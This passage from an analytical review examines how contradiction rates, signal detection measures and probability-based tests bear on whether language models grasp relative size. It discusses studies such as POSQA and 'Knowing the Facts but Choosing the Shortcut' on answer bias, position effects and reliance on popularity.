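The formula is useful as a diagnostic because p and q vary from pair to pair in practice. A model might have firm true beliefs about four fifths of the pairs and firm false beliefs about the rest. It would say "yes" to 80% of true questions and 20% of false ones, so the formula would predict contradictions on 32% of pairs, but the model would never contradict itself. An observed rate far below the prediction suggests that the errors come from settled mistakes about particular objects, while a rate close to the prediction suggests that the model's answers vary from one question to the next much as independent draws would.

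### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, provides a way to separate what a model can tell apart from how readily it says "yes". It assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence for "yes", with more on average when "yes" is true. The model says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for true and for false questions, measured in units of its spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

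d′ = z(p) − z(q)

c = −½ (z(p) + z(q))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. For the model that leans neither way, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. For the model that leans towards "yes", z(0.965) is 1.81 and z(0.55) is 0.13, so d′ is 1.69 and c is −0.97. On this measure, the two models tell true from false almost equally well, and the difference between their contradiction rates, 32% and 55% of pairs, is due to answer bias alone.

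Real models can differ in the same way. Dong and colleagues looked at a benchmark on when a model should call an outside tool, such as a search engine. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over cases where they should and shouldn't call one. But Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi called one in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

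Dong and colleagues also used reversed questions to find out what kind of bias a model had. One test asked whether using a tool was wise, and then whether it was a mistake. A preference for the word "no" makes a model look reluctant to use the tool on the first wording and eager on the second, while real reluctance makes it look reluctant on both. In four of the 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance came from a preference for "no". The other 12 stayed reluctant after correcting for that preference. The opposite-word swap can be used in a similar way for questions about size.

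The criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged whether an AI had written a text. Telling them that 80% of the texts came from an AI, instead of 20%, moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. Across all 72, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. If a prompt moved the criterion that far for the model that leans neither way, the model's contradiction rate would rise from 32% to about 63%, with no change in its ability to tell true from false. Two testers using different prompts could therefore correctly report very different contradiction rates for the same model.

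The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for true and false questions. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested a related assumption on three models answering factual questions, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence. The spread differed between right and wrong answers in all 42 conditions. When spreads differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even if the model's ability to tell true from false stays the same, so the match between 1.68 and 1.69 shouldn't be taken as exact. A tester who can read the probabilities can avoid the assumption by counting how often "yes" is more probable on a true question than on its false partner.

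### Consistent answers without any grasp of size

Consistent answers don't prove that a model has a concept. A model might, for example, treat the object with the longer name as bigger. "Suitcase" has eight letters and "piano" has five, so it would answer "no", "yes", "yes" and "no" to the four forms of the question, as if suitcases were bigger than pianos. It would never contradict itself on any pair, and it would also pass a test with chains of three objects, because "has a longer name than" follows the same logic as "bigger than".

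If long names are no more common among big objects than among small ones, a model using this rule will be right about half the time, so its accuracy will reveal the problem. A rule that happens to pick the bigger object in 70% of pairs is harder to detect. It gives p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, a d′ of about 1.05, and no contradictions. Sensitivity measures how well the answers track the truth, but not how the model arrives at them.

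One realistic rule of this kind is to choose the more famous object. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) warns that surface cues like this can look like knowledge. To rule out such a cue, a tester needs pairs in which it points to the smaller object.

A model can also be accurate but inconsistent. Jang and colleagues tested a model called RoBERTa-large on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It gave the right label 90% of the time, but when they reversed the order of the sentences, leaving the tag on each, it kept its label in only 64% of cases. People were right less often, 77% of the time, but kept their label in 96% of cases. The researchers had trained the model on only one order, though, so its inconsistency may reflect an unfamiliar layout more than a failure to understand the sentences.

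### How much a contradiction counts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight of a contradiction:

odds of no concept after a contradiction = odds before × (probability of a contradiction without the concept ÷ probability of one with it).

A contradiction is evidence that a model lacks a concept only if it is more likely without the concept than with it. Suppose the odds start at even, and a model without the concept would guess, giving it a 50% chance of a contradiction. If a model with the concept would lean neither way, its chance is 32%. A contradiction is then about 1.6 times as likely without the concept, and seeing one raises the probability that the concept is missing from 50% to 61%. If a model with the concept would lean towards "yes", its chance is 55%, and a contradiction lowers the probability to 48%. If the only way to lack the concept were to follow the rule about long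 names, a single contradiction would prove that the model had the concept, because following that rule never produces one.

Testing more pairs doesn't necessarily help show whether a model has the concept. Suppose a model contradicts itself in 50 of 100 pairs. That result is about 1,000 times as likely if the model is guessing as it is if the model has the concept and doesn't lean towards either answer. But it is only about 1.5 times as likely under guessing as it is if the model has the concept and leans towards "yes". Someone who compares guessing only with the case of no lean will be very confident that the model lacks the concept, even though the data hardly support that conclusion.

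The pairs without contradictions are more informative. If a model can't tell true questions from false ones, p equals q, and its consistent pairs will split evenly between right and wrong, however strong its bias. The model that leans towards "yes" gets both answers right in 43% of pairs and both wrong in only 2%. To show that a model lacks the concept, a critic should therefore show that its consistent pairs are wrong about as often as they are right. An even split would be much stronger evidence than a high contradiction rate, though with obscure objects it could still reflect missing facts.

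### Reading probabilities instead of asking

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can also test it without asking questions, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two statements, such as "A piano is bigger than a suitcase" and "A suitcase is bigger than a piano". The results often differ from those of tests that use questions.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct measurement of word probabilities on six models. To test grammar directly, a tester can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is". In the prompted version, the tester quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but a real model may not, because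 it also has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned to the quoted words, and report the result in the required form. Across tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar, direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The two methods agreed less as the prompts became less like ordinary text prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

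Hu and Levy were partly answering the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He noted that people may correct a slip if they have more time, but that more time doesn't help a language model. Hu and Levy suggested that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested which models' performance is most reduced by the demands of a task. They measured four abilities in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using an easier and a harder method for each ability. For number puzzles, the harder method had the model produce the solution, while the easier one compared the probabilities it assigned to a fixed set of solutions. The gap in performance between the two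 methods was generally smaller for larger models, though this effect was not statistically significant for one of the four abilities. The gap also shrank as one model was trained. A small model's contradictions about pianos are therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than a large model's, because the demands of the question are more likely to have caused them.

Later work complicates the idea that a model's probabilities show its true competence. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models on grammar. Measuring probabilities directly was more accurate than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate above that size. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's prompted answers also predicted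 its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, so asking a model doesn't seem to give special access to its probabilities.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found the same reversal in 95 models. They turned the options in ten multiple-choice datasets into statements and checked whether each model gave the true one the highest probability. Accuracy on this measure rose slowly with model size, while accuracy on prompted questions rose sharply and overtook it. For large models, then, a low score from sentence probabilities may be the misleading one. A true sentence can get a low probability because of its style or wording, or because people seldom write down obvious facts, such as that pianos are bigger than suitcases.

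Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, shows how much the form of the question matters. He tested whether 17 models could use emphasis correctly, as in "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" versus "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". In some larger models, asking which of two sentences was better worked much better than comparing the probabilities the models assigned to them. Asking yes-or-no questions about one sentence at a time generally did worse than asking for a choice between two. When he marked the emphasis with random punctuation, yes-or-no answers were near chance, while probabilities stayed above chance in every model. The usual argument from contradictory answers also relies on yes-or-no questions, which can miss an ability that other methods detect.

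For the side-by-side choice, he asked in both orders and added up the log probabilities of the right answers and of the wrong answers, which cancels a preference for whichever sentence comes first. He scored yes-or-no questions similarly. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies, that method, applied to size, counts a pair as correct whenever "yes" is more probable on the true question than on the false one. The model that favours "yes" passes easily, even though it contradicts itself in 55% of pairs. But the method always picks one winner, as does comparing the probabilities of the two statements, so swapping the order can't produce a contradiction under either method. Their consistency comes from the scoring. Only their accuracy on pairs where surface cues don't help is evidence that the model can compare sizes.

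## Size questions asked in several wordings

In 2023, researchers put thousands of questions like the one about the piano and the suitcase to real models. Shu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *POSQA*, wrote 12,000 questions about 92 things, from a proton to the universe, and took the sizes from Nikon's Universcale, a guide to the relative sizes of known objects. They used four templates, with 3,000 questions each:

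- Is A bigger than B?
- Is A smaller than B?
- Which one is bigger between A and B?
- Which one is smaller between A and B?

The same pairs appear in the dataset with both "bigger" and "smaller", but the order of the two items is not systematically reversed. The models were GPT-3 Davinci, GPT-3.5 Turbo (an early ChatGPT model) and four sizes of Flan-T5, a family of much smaller models. All the main tests ran at temperature zero.

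| Model | Yes-or-no accuracy | Yes-or-no macro-F1 | "Which one" accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small (80 million parameters) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Flan-T5-Base (250 million) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Flan-T5-Large (780 million) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

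Guessing would score 0.50 on either kind of question. Davinci's answers to the yes-or-no questions seem to show almost no knowledge of size, and a model with a sixtieth of its parameters scores higher on them.

### One reply almost every time

Another possible explanation for Davinci's score is that it gave the same reply to almost every question. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for "yes" replies and one for "no" replies. Each score is high only if the model gives that reply to most of the questions where that reply is correct and to few of the others. A model that always says "yes" gets 0.67 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 is 0.33, close to Davinci's 0.38.

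Every pair appears with both "bigger" and "smaller", so half of the right answers are "yes". If nearly all replies contained a "yes" or a "no", Davinci's accuracy of 0.52 and macro-F1 of 0.38 imply that it gave the same reply to about 97% of the questions, though the scores don't show which reply. Davinci must therefore have contradicted itself on more than nine pairs in ten, by giving the same answer to "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is A smaller than B?".

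The result mostly measures answer bias, because a model with such a strong habit can't score much above 0.53 on these questions, whatever it has learned. The few replies that didn't follow the habit were right at least two thirds of the time, but they are too few to show much about what Davinci had learned.

Davinci's accuracy on "which one" questions was 0.69. A habit of saying "yes" can't explain that score, because "yes" doesn't answer these questions, and neither can a habit of choosing the first-named object, which would be right exactly half the time. Something in the model was tracking size, at least roughly, though this may have been only an association of "virus" with tiny things and "galaxy" with vast ones. The models did make more mistakes when the two sizes were close. The AIDS virus caused the most errors of any item, and Mars the fewest.

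For GPT-3.5 Turbo, macro-F1 equals accuracy, so it didn't lean strongly towards either reply. But its accuracy of 0.69 is compatible with very different levels of consistency. A model would get that score if it never contradicted itself but was wrong about 31% of the pairs, or if it contradicted itself on 62% of pairs and was right about the rest. Shu and colleagues don't report which is closer to the truth.

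### Wrong first word, right explanation

Davinci also tended to open with the wrong answer and then explain the right one, especially on yes-or-no questions. Shu and colleagues suspect that this came from how the software sampled the first word. But accuracy on 50 yes-or-no questions was 0.52 at each temperature they tried (0, 0.5 and 1), which is evidence against their explanation. More likely, Davinci gave one reply such a high probability that changing the temperature made no difference.

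Davinci's explanation gave the relative sizes correctly, even though it came after the model's own wrong answer. This is what one would expect if "yes" came from a habit and the explanation came from what the model had learned about the objects. The paper does not say how many replies followed this pattern, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The effect of asking Davinci to reason before answering fits the same account. On the 50 yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.62, only five more right answers. The rise in macro-F1 from 0.38 to 0.62 is more informative, because it means Davinci had stopped giving nearly every question the same answer.

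### Adding sizes to the prompt

One way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or the concept is to state the two sizes in the question. Shu and colleagues did this and also tried several less helpful additions.

| Added before the question | Davinci, yes or no | Davinci, "which one" | Turbo, yes or no | Turbo, "which one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| A sentence by GPT-3 on each object's size | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
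| The exact sizes | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same sentences with the sizes blanked out | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| The two sizes exchanged | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

When given the exact sizes, Davinci chose the right object 89% of the time, whether the question asked for the bigger or the smaller one. That would be hard to do without some grasp of what "bigger" and "smaller" mean. It scored 16 points lower on yes-or-no questions that gave the same sizes, so missing facts can't explain the difference.

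The position of the sizes mattered even more. On a sample of 50 yes-or-no questions, Davinci scored 0.88 when a sentence giving both sizes came before the question, but 0.50, no better than chance, when it came after. On "which one" questions, the same change lowered its score by only four points.

The sentences in the row with blanked-out sizes raised Turbo's accuracy by 11 points on yes-or-no questions and lowered it by nine on the others, even though they gave no sizes. A gap of about ten points between two wordings of a size question may therefore not reflect what the model knows about size.

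### When the prompt gives false sizes

Swapping the two sizes lowered Turbo's accuracy to 0.38 on yes-or-no questions and 0.29 on "which one" questions. Shu and colleagues infer that language models rely more on the prompt than on what they learned in training, and worry that someone could mislead a model into doing harm.

A low score here means the model agreed with the prompt. Turbo gave the answer that followed from the stated sizes on 62% of yes-or-no questions and 71% of the others. If it had used only the stated numbers, and compared them as well as it did when they were true, it would have agreed with the prompt about 90% of the time. So what it had learned about the objects still had some influence on its answers.

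Whether agreeing with the prompt is a mistake depends on what the person asking wants. Someone who writes that a piano is 50 centimetres long and a suitcase two metres, and then asks which is bigger, may be describing a toy piano, setting an exercise, or making an error they would like the model to catch. The prompts did not specify which of these to assume, and the paper reports no human answers to the same prompts.

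The distinction matters little for the concept of size, because working out that the suitcase is bigger takes the same grasp of "bigger" whether the premises are true or false. The worry about harm is reasonable, but it concerns whether a model rejects false premises, which a model can fail to do while still understanding the comparison.

### Lack of understanding or a bad question?

Shu and colleagues conclude that even large models may lack real-world understanding when they answer basic questions about size. A defender of the models would reply that the form of the question kept the models from showing what they knew.

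The defender is right about Davinci. Its yes-or-no score reflects a habit, and the score rises when the question is worded to prevent the habit, when the model reasons first, or when the sizes appear in a convenient place. This defense is weaker for Turbo, which had no such habit and still got more than a quarter of the "which one" questions wrong. On a sample of 100 questions, Turbo scored 0.77, while people scored 0.88 from memory and, oddly, 0.86 when they could look things up.

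Most of Turbo's errors disappeared once it had the sizes, so the most likely cause is that it lacked those facts or failed to retrieve them. The results support the paper's more careful claim that the models' understanding of size was not robust, but none of them shows that the models had no concept of size.

### A house inside a light bulb

Which object is bigger also depends on the situation. If a house is inside a light bulb, the bulb must be bigger. Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023), in *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, wrote 139 sentence templates in which, for example, one thing contains, fills or covers another, and added nouns to make 1,112 sentences. Some describe ordinary scenes, like a key box that contains a key. Others reverse the usual sizes, like a key box that contains a monitor. After each sentence, they asked GPT-3 which object was bigger "in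 this situation".

| | Ordinary scenes | Reversed scenes | No scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.856 | 0.415 | 0.764 |
| People | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.791 |

GPT-3 scored higher than people on the ordinary scenes but worse than chance on the reversed ones. Scoring below chance here is a sign that a model has learned the usual sizes, since a model that hadn't would get about half of the reversed scenes right, as the small model BERT did (0.515). ALBERT-XXLarge, which did much better than BERT on ordinary scenes, scored only 0.346 on reversed ones.

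GPT-3's errors depended on the wording. When the reversed sentence contained "in" or "into", GPT-3 scored 0.567 and people scored 0.829. When only a verb such as "fills" implied the sizes, people scored 0.769, but GPT-3 scored 0.296, so it gave the usual answer about 70% of the time. Kondo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 can infer the size relation from some prepositions but not from verbs.

With the exchanged sizes, by contrast, the answers mostly followed the prompt rather than stored knowledge. This is probably because those prompts stated the sizes outright, whereas the reader has to infer them from a sentence about a refrigerator filling a bin. On an inferential account of concepts, GPT-3's unreliability at this inference is a more serious failure than saying "yes" too often, because getting from "X contains Y" to "X is bigger than Y" is arguably part of understanding size. The puzzle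 about the trophy and the suitcase requires the same inference. Some of the sentences, such as one about a desk covered by a handkerchief, are odd enough to excuse a few errors, but people who read the same sentences did not fall back on the usual sizes.

More recent models still let the usual answer override the evidence in a related task. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models that take pictures and text on counting the parts of things. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. People stayed near perfect. The models relied more on the picture when they could reason first or when the prompt warned that the count might be unusual, so they had been able to detect the evidence but had not fully used it.

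### A bird's legs and a tricycle's wheels

Panas, Seth and Belle (2024) asked about number instead of size in *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fill a gap in sentences such as one comparing the number of legs on a bird with the number of wheels on a tricycle. The right word was always "more", "less" or "same". Nine subjects and their possible parts gave 6,003 comparisons, many of which involve a zero, such as the number of wheels on a sparrow. In separate prompts, they asked the models for each number by itself.

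The models were often wrong about the numbers, especially when the correct number was zero. GPT-3.5 tended to say that a unicycle has one of each part, a bicycle two and a tricycle three. The researchers think this is because people rarely write down what a thing lacks.

The models also did poorly on the comparisons. GPT-4 scored 0.585 when the gap came before "than" and 0.444 when it came before "to/than", which the researchers used so that the grammar would not favour any answer. Always choosing the most common answer would score 0.37. One reply was that a bicycle has both a greater and a smaller number of handlebars than a car has exhaust pipes. Panas and colleagues conclude that the models can only do statistical inference and do not reason, partly because neither model ever answered "same" before "than". They take this to mean that the models relied on grammar instead of comparing the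 numbers.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. "The same than" isn't English, so a person filling the gap would avoid it too. Avoiding "same" also limits the score. If the most common answer is right for 37% of the comparisons, then "more" and "less" are each right for at most 37%, and "same" is right for between 26% and 37%. A model that never says "same" gets all of those wrong, so its maximum score is between about 0.63 and 0.74. GPT-4 scored 0.585, which is not far below that. Where the two numbers differed, it chose correctly between "more" and "less" in roughly 79% to 93% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in only about 56% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

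GPT-4 did worse with the other wording. When it had given both numbers correctly elsewhere, it chose the right word only 47% of the time before "to/than", compared with 62% before "than". "To/than" is awkward in a sentence, but a system that reliably compared the two numbers should cope with it. The results support the claim that GPT-4's comparisons were fragile, but not the claim that it made none, and it is hard to see how it could have memorised comparisons as unusual as a sparrow's wheels with a tricycle's legs.

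### Models from 2025 and 2026

All the models in these three text-only tests are several generations old. A literature search in October 2026 found no rerun of the 12,000 size questions on a model from 2025 or 2026, and no comparable test of whether current models answer consistently about the sizes of everyday objects. The evidence below therefore comes from related tasks.

The closest test covers dates and places. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to compare every pair of items in a set, in both orders, then found the single order that best fitted the answers. Their inconsistency score is the number of answers that contradict that order, as a percentage of the maximum possible. For the relative positions of 20 American cities, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all scored about 1% or less. For dates, they scored between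 1% and 4% on a set of recent items and between 9% and 15% on a set of ancient ones, which suggests that many of the conflicts came from uncertain knowledge of the dates. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 24% to 27% on dates.

Lin and colleagues also described invented maps to the models, so the models didn't need to remember anything. GPT-4o made no errors when it had each place's coordinates. When it had only the distance and direction from each place to the next, it got about 72% of the relations wrong. With the same information, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, got at most about 3% wrong. Both descriptions give enough information to draw the same map, so GPT-4o's errors came from combining the steps, not from failing to understand "east of".

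*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the wording of size questions. It gives a model a list of comparisons, such as who is taller or heavier than whom, then rewrites some of them by using the opposite word and swapping the names. The relations include invented ones like "more zorbic than", which a model can't have learned facts about. On rewritten problems about "before" and "after", GPT-5 was right 90.5% of the time under one procedure and 82.8% under another. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original logic questions right but was consistent across rewordings in only 86.6% of cases.

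Replacing a word with its opposite seems, by itself, to affect the accuracy of larger models less. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* found that models were generally less accurate when asked for the smaller of two things, such as cities, than when asked for the larger, but the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

Researchers also get typical sizes from newer models. *Real-Time Indoor Object SLAM with LLM-Enhanced Priors* (2025) describes a mapping system for robots that gets the usual length, width and height of objects from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) used heights and widths from GPT-4o to make pictures in which, for example, a cherry is bigger than a squirrel, though its researchers had to remove some wrong sizes by hand. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used 727 such examples to test whether ten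 models answer from the picture or from the usual sizes, not whether their answers agree across wordings.

These results make it unlikely that a large current model would often say "yes" both ways about a piano and a suitcase, because both objects are familiar and they differ greatly in size. Contradictions are more likely when the objects are obscure or the model has to work out their sizes from several statements. This is a guess until someone tests current models on all four forms of the question.

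## Comparisons checked against the model's own figures

Shu and colleagues' results left open whether GPT-3.5 Turbo had never learned the sizes it got wrong or had learned them but not used them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Hans Hergen Lehmann and colleagues separate these explanations by asking a model which of two things is larger, asking in separate prompts for the figure for each, and checking whether the model's choice agrees with its figures.

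### Asking for the choice and the figures

The test covers ten attributes from Wikidata, a public database: river length, building height, mountain elevation, city population, country population, stadium capacity, student numbers, social media followers, the heat of chilli peppers, and atomic number. For most attributes, the researchers took about 1,000 widely viewed entries. They paired each entry with two others chosen at random, one from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half, so the pairs included both near ties and wide gaps.

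The researchers gave each model 12 prompts per pair. They used three templates to ask which of the two was larger and three to ask which was smaller, and ran each template in both orders. The right answer was always a name, so a habit of saying "yes" couldn't affect the result. They also asked for each figure in three further prompts and kept the model's most confident reply. They tested ten open models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters that anyone can download. In the main tests, the models ran at temperature zero and did not write out their reasoning.

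The study uses three scores.

- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of choices that are right.
- **Internal consistency** is the share of choices that agree with the order implied by the model's own figures.
- **Numerical accuracy** is the share of comparisons in which those figures imply the right order.

The dataset includes the Mystic River (113 km) and the Bega River (256 km). Suppose a model gives their lengths as 150 km and 200 km. Both figures are well off the true lengths, but they put the rivers in the right order, so numerical accuracy for this pair is 100%. If the model treats the Bega as longer in eight of the 12 prompts, its pairwise accuracy and internal consistency are both 67%. If it had given 200 km for the Mystic and 150 km for the Bega and made the same choices, pairwise accuracy would still be 67%, but internal consistency would be 33% and numerical accuracy zero.

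Numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy. When a model's choice conflicts with its figures, one is right and the other is wrong, so higher numerical accuracy means the figures were right in most of the conflicts.

The smallest models barely beat guessing when they had to choose. Larger models chose better, but not always because their figures were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much bigger models but made worse choices.

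Two details of the scoring weaken these results a little. If a reply contained several numbers, the software used the one closest to the truth, which raises the measured accuracy of the figures but not of the choices. The researchers also dropped every trial without a usable answer. Llama3-8B failed to give a usable figure in 11% of trials on average, and in 48% for one attribute, so its high numerical accuracy may partly reflect that hard cases were dropped. Mistral-7B failed in under 1%, so it is the better example of a small model that gives good figures but makes poor choices.

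A critic could accept the finding but deny that it supports crediting the models with the concept. Someone who can recite that one river is 113 km long and another 256 km, but can't say which is longer, seems to lack the concept in dispute. A defender can answer that the models may have failed before the comparison began. A model that replies with a single name has to retrieve two lengths and compare them without writing either down, and a wrong choice doesn't show which step failed. GPT-3 Davinci chose well when the prompt stated the sizes, which suggests that retrieval is often the weak step, though Davinci is a different model.

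### Order, fame and word association

If the model's own figures don't determine its choice, the obvious alternative explanations, such as popularity, are hard to study because they often match the right answer. The entry with more page views is the larger one in 68% of the country pairs and 61% of the river pairs. For chemical elements it is the larger one in only 24% of pairs, since light elements such as carbon and oxygen are better known.

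Lehmann and colleagues therefore labelled every trial by whether each of four influences favoured the right answer.

- **Order:** whether the larger object comes first in the prompt.
- **Popularity:** whether the larger object has more page views.
- **Word association:** whether the larger object's name is closer to words such as "longest" than to words such as "shortest". They measured this with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. The measure favours the wrong river in the example, because "Mystic River" is closer to the words for length.
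- **Own figures:** whether the model's figures imply the right order.

Four yes-or-no labels give 16 combinations. For each template, the researchers found the rarest combination and sampled the same number of trials from each of the other 15. In the resulting subset, each influence favours the right answer half the time, regardless of the other three, so the effect of knowledge can't be attributed to fame. Depending on the model, this left only 77 to 288 of roughly 4,700 country trials, though thousands of river trials remained.

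They measured each influence by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the influence favours the right answer ÷ accuracy when it does not.

A ratio of 1 means no effect. When measuring the effect of order, the researchers inverted any ratio below 1, because some models prefer the first name and others the last.

| Influence | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | nearly 2 for Qwen3-1.7B; the strongest surface cue in every model |
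| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Own figures | about 1.5 in the largest models |

In most of the small and mid-sized models, order had a higher ratio than the model's own figures. Suppose a model with a ratio of 2 is right half the time overall. It is then right in 67% of trials when the larger object is in the favourable position and in 33% when it isn't. The model must therefore contradict itself on at least a third of pairs, answering correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other.

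The popularity result is some evidence that the models grasp the direction of a comparison. A model that always named the more famous river would gain on questions about the longer river and lose equally on questions about the shorter one, so its ratio pooled over all six templates would be 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that the models tended to treat fame as a sign of size, and chose the less famous object when asked for the smaller. People also use this clue, and that doesn't show that they lack the concept of size. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment by Goldstein and Gigerenzer in which people who recognised only one of two cities judged it the more populous in a median of 93% of cases.

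The result for order is the most secure, because the researchers controlled the order. They could only observe popularity and word association, which may be correlated with cues they didn't measure. They calculated how strong a hidden cue would need to be to explain away each effect. For order in Qwen3-1.7B, the cue would need a risk ratio of 3.28 with both the order and the right answers. For popularity and word association, 1.1 to 1.6 would be enough.

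Comparisons between models are less reliable. A gain of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.5 if accuracy starts at 40%, but only 1.33 if it starts at 60%. The paper warns against comparing ratios across models for this reason, but it also uses such comparisons, alongside better evidence, to support its claim that a model's own figures matter more as models grow.

### Predicting choices from surface cues

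Lehmann and colleagues also tested how well surface cues alone could predict each model's choices. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to those choices. Its only inputs were which object was more popular and which was more strongly associated with words for "large", and it could also learn a preference for the first or second position. They gave it no lengths, heights or populations.

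For the smallest models, this formula predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. It was right 59% and 60% of the time for the two models with 1 billion parameters, 69% for Qwen3-1.7B, and between 64% and 70% for the rest. For larger models, the figures predicted the choices better, though the formula came close.

The paper concludes that shortcuts largely override reasoning in the smaller models, but this is too strong for the two smallest. The formula predicts 59% of their choices, and a coin flip would predict half, so most of their behaviour remains unexplained and much of it may be noise. The comparison also favoured the formula, because it was fitted to each model's choices and the model's own figures were not.

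In individual trials where the model's own figures and the surface cues favored different answers, choices that matched the figures were usually right, while choices that matched the cues were wrong much more often. Small models more often followed the cues in these trials, and large models more often followed the figures.

The researchers swapped the two names and asked again in trials where the model's own figures and the cues had both favoured the chosen object. OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B named the same object in roughly 80% of these trials, while OLMo2-7B often switched to the other. Since all three models' original answers agreed with their own figures, only the swap showed how often OLMo2-7B's answer had depended on position.

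### Why larger models choose better

Larger models seem to follow their own figures when the figures are most useful. Lehmann and colleagues compared trials in which a model followed its figures against the surface cues with trials in which it followed the cues against its figures. They averaged the gap between the model's two figures in each group of trials, then divided the difference between the averages by the typical spread within a group. The result, Cohen's d, was about 0.04 for models with 1 billion parameters and about 0.79 for those with 32 billion. Large models were therefore much more likely to follow their figures when the two were far apart, while the gap made almost no difference for small models. Large models also relied more on surface cues when their figures were inaccurate or varied with the wording of the question.

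The researchers infer that larger models choose between two strategies, and suggest that this may be a form of metacognition, or awareness of what one knows. A simpler mechanism would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always combines a rough estimate of both lengths with a slight bias towards one position and towards the famous name. The bias would determine the answer only when the lengths are close. Such a model never switches strategy and doesn't need to be aware of how good its knowledge is. The comparison is only descriptive, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show which explanation is right.

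### One model, different comparisons

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tracked the same habits through training in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries was larger. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the text, a model first chose the country that had appeared most often in training, then the one in a particular position, and only later the larger one. With 0.01% or none, it never progressed beyond choosing by position. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequent names weakened and the correct comparison emerged sooner. This shows that the fame cue is caused by how often names appear in the training text, at least in models of this size.

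Another run left a fifth of the country pairs out of the added sentences. The model learned to compare those pairs about as well as the others, so it had not just memorised each comparison.

Chan and colleagues then examined OLMo-2 models at various points in training. On country area, the 1B and 7B models never learned the comparison, while the 13B and 32B models did. For the 32B model, the researchers reported how swapping the order affected each pair. They mostly selected cases with a strong position effect and added country area as a contrast.

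| Which is larger, later or richer? | Tokens seen in training | Contradictory pairs | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country area | 5 trillion | 12.8% | 78.1% | 9.1% |
| University student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Film box office | 1 trillion | 42.6% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| University founding year | 1 trillion | 35.0% | 34.6% | 30.4% |

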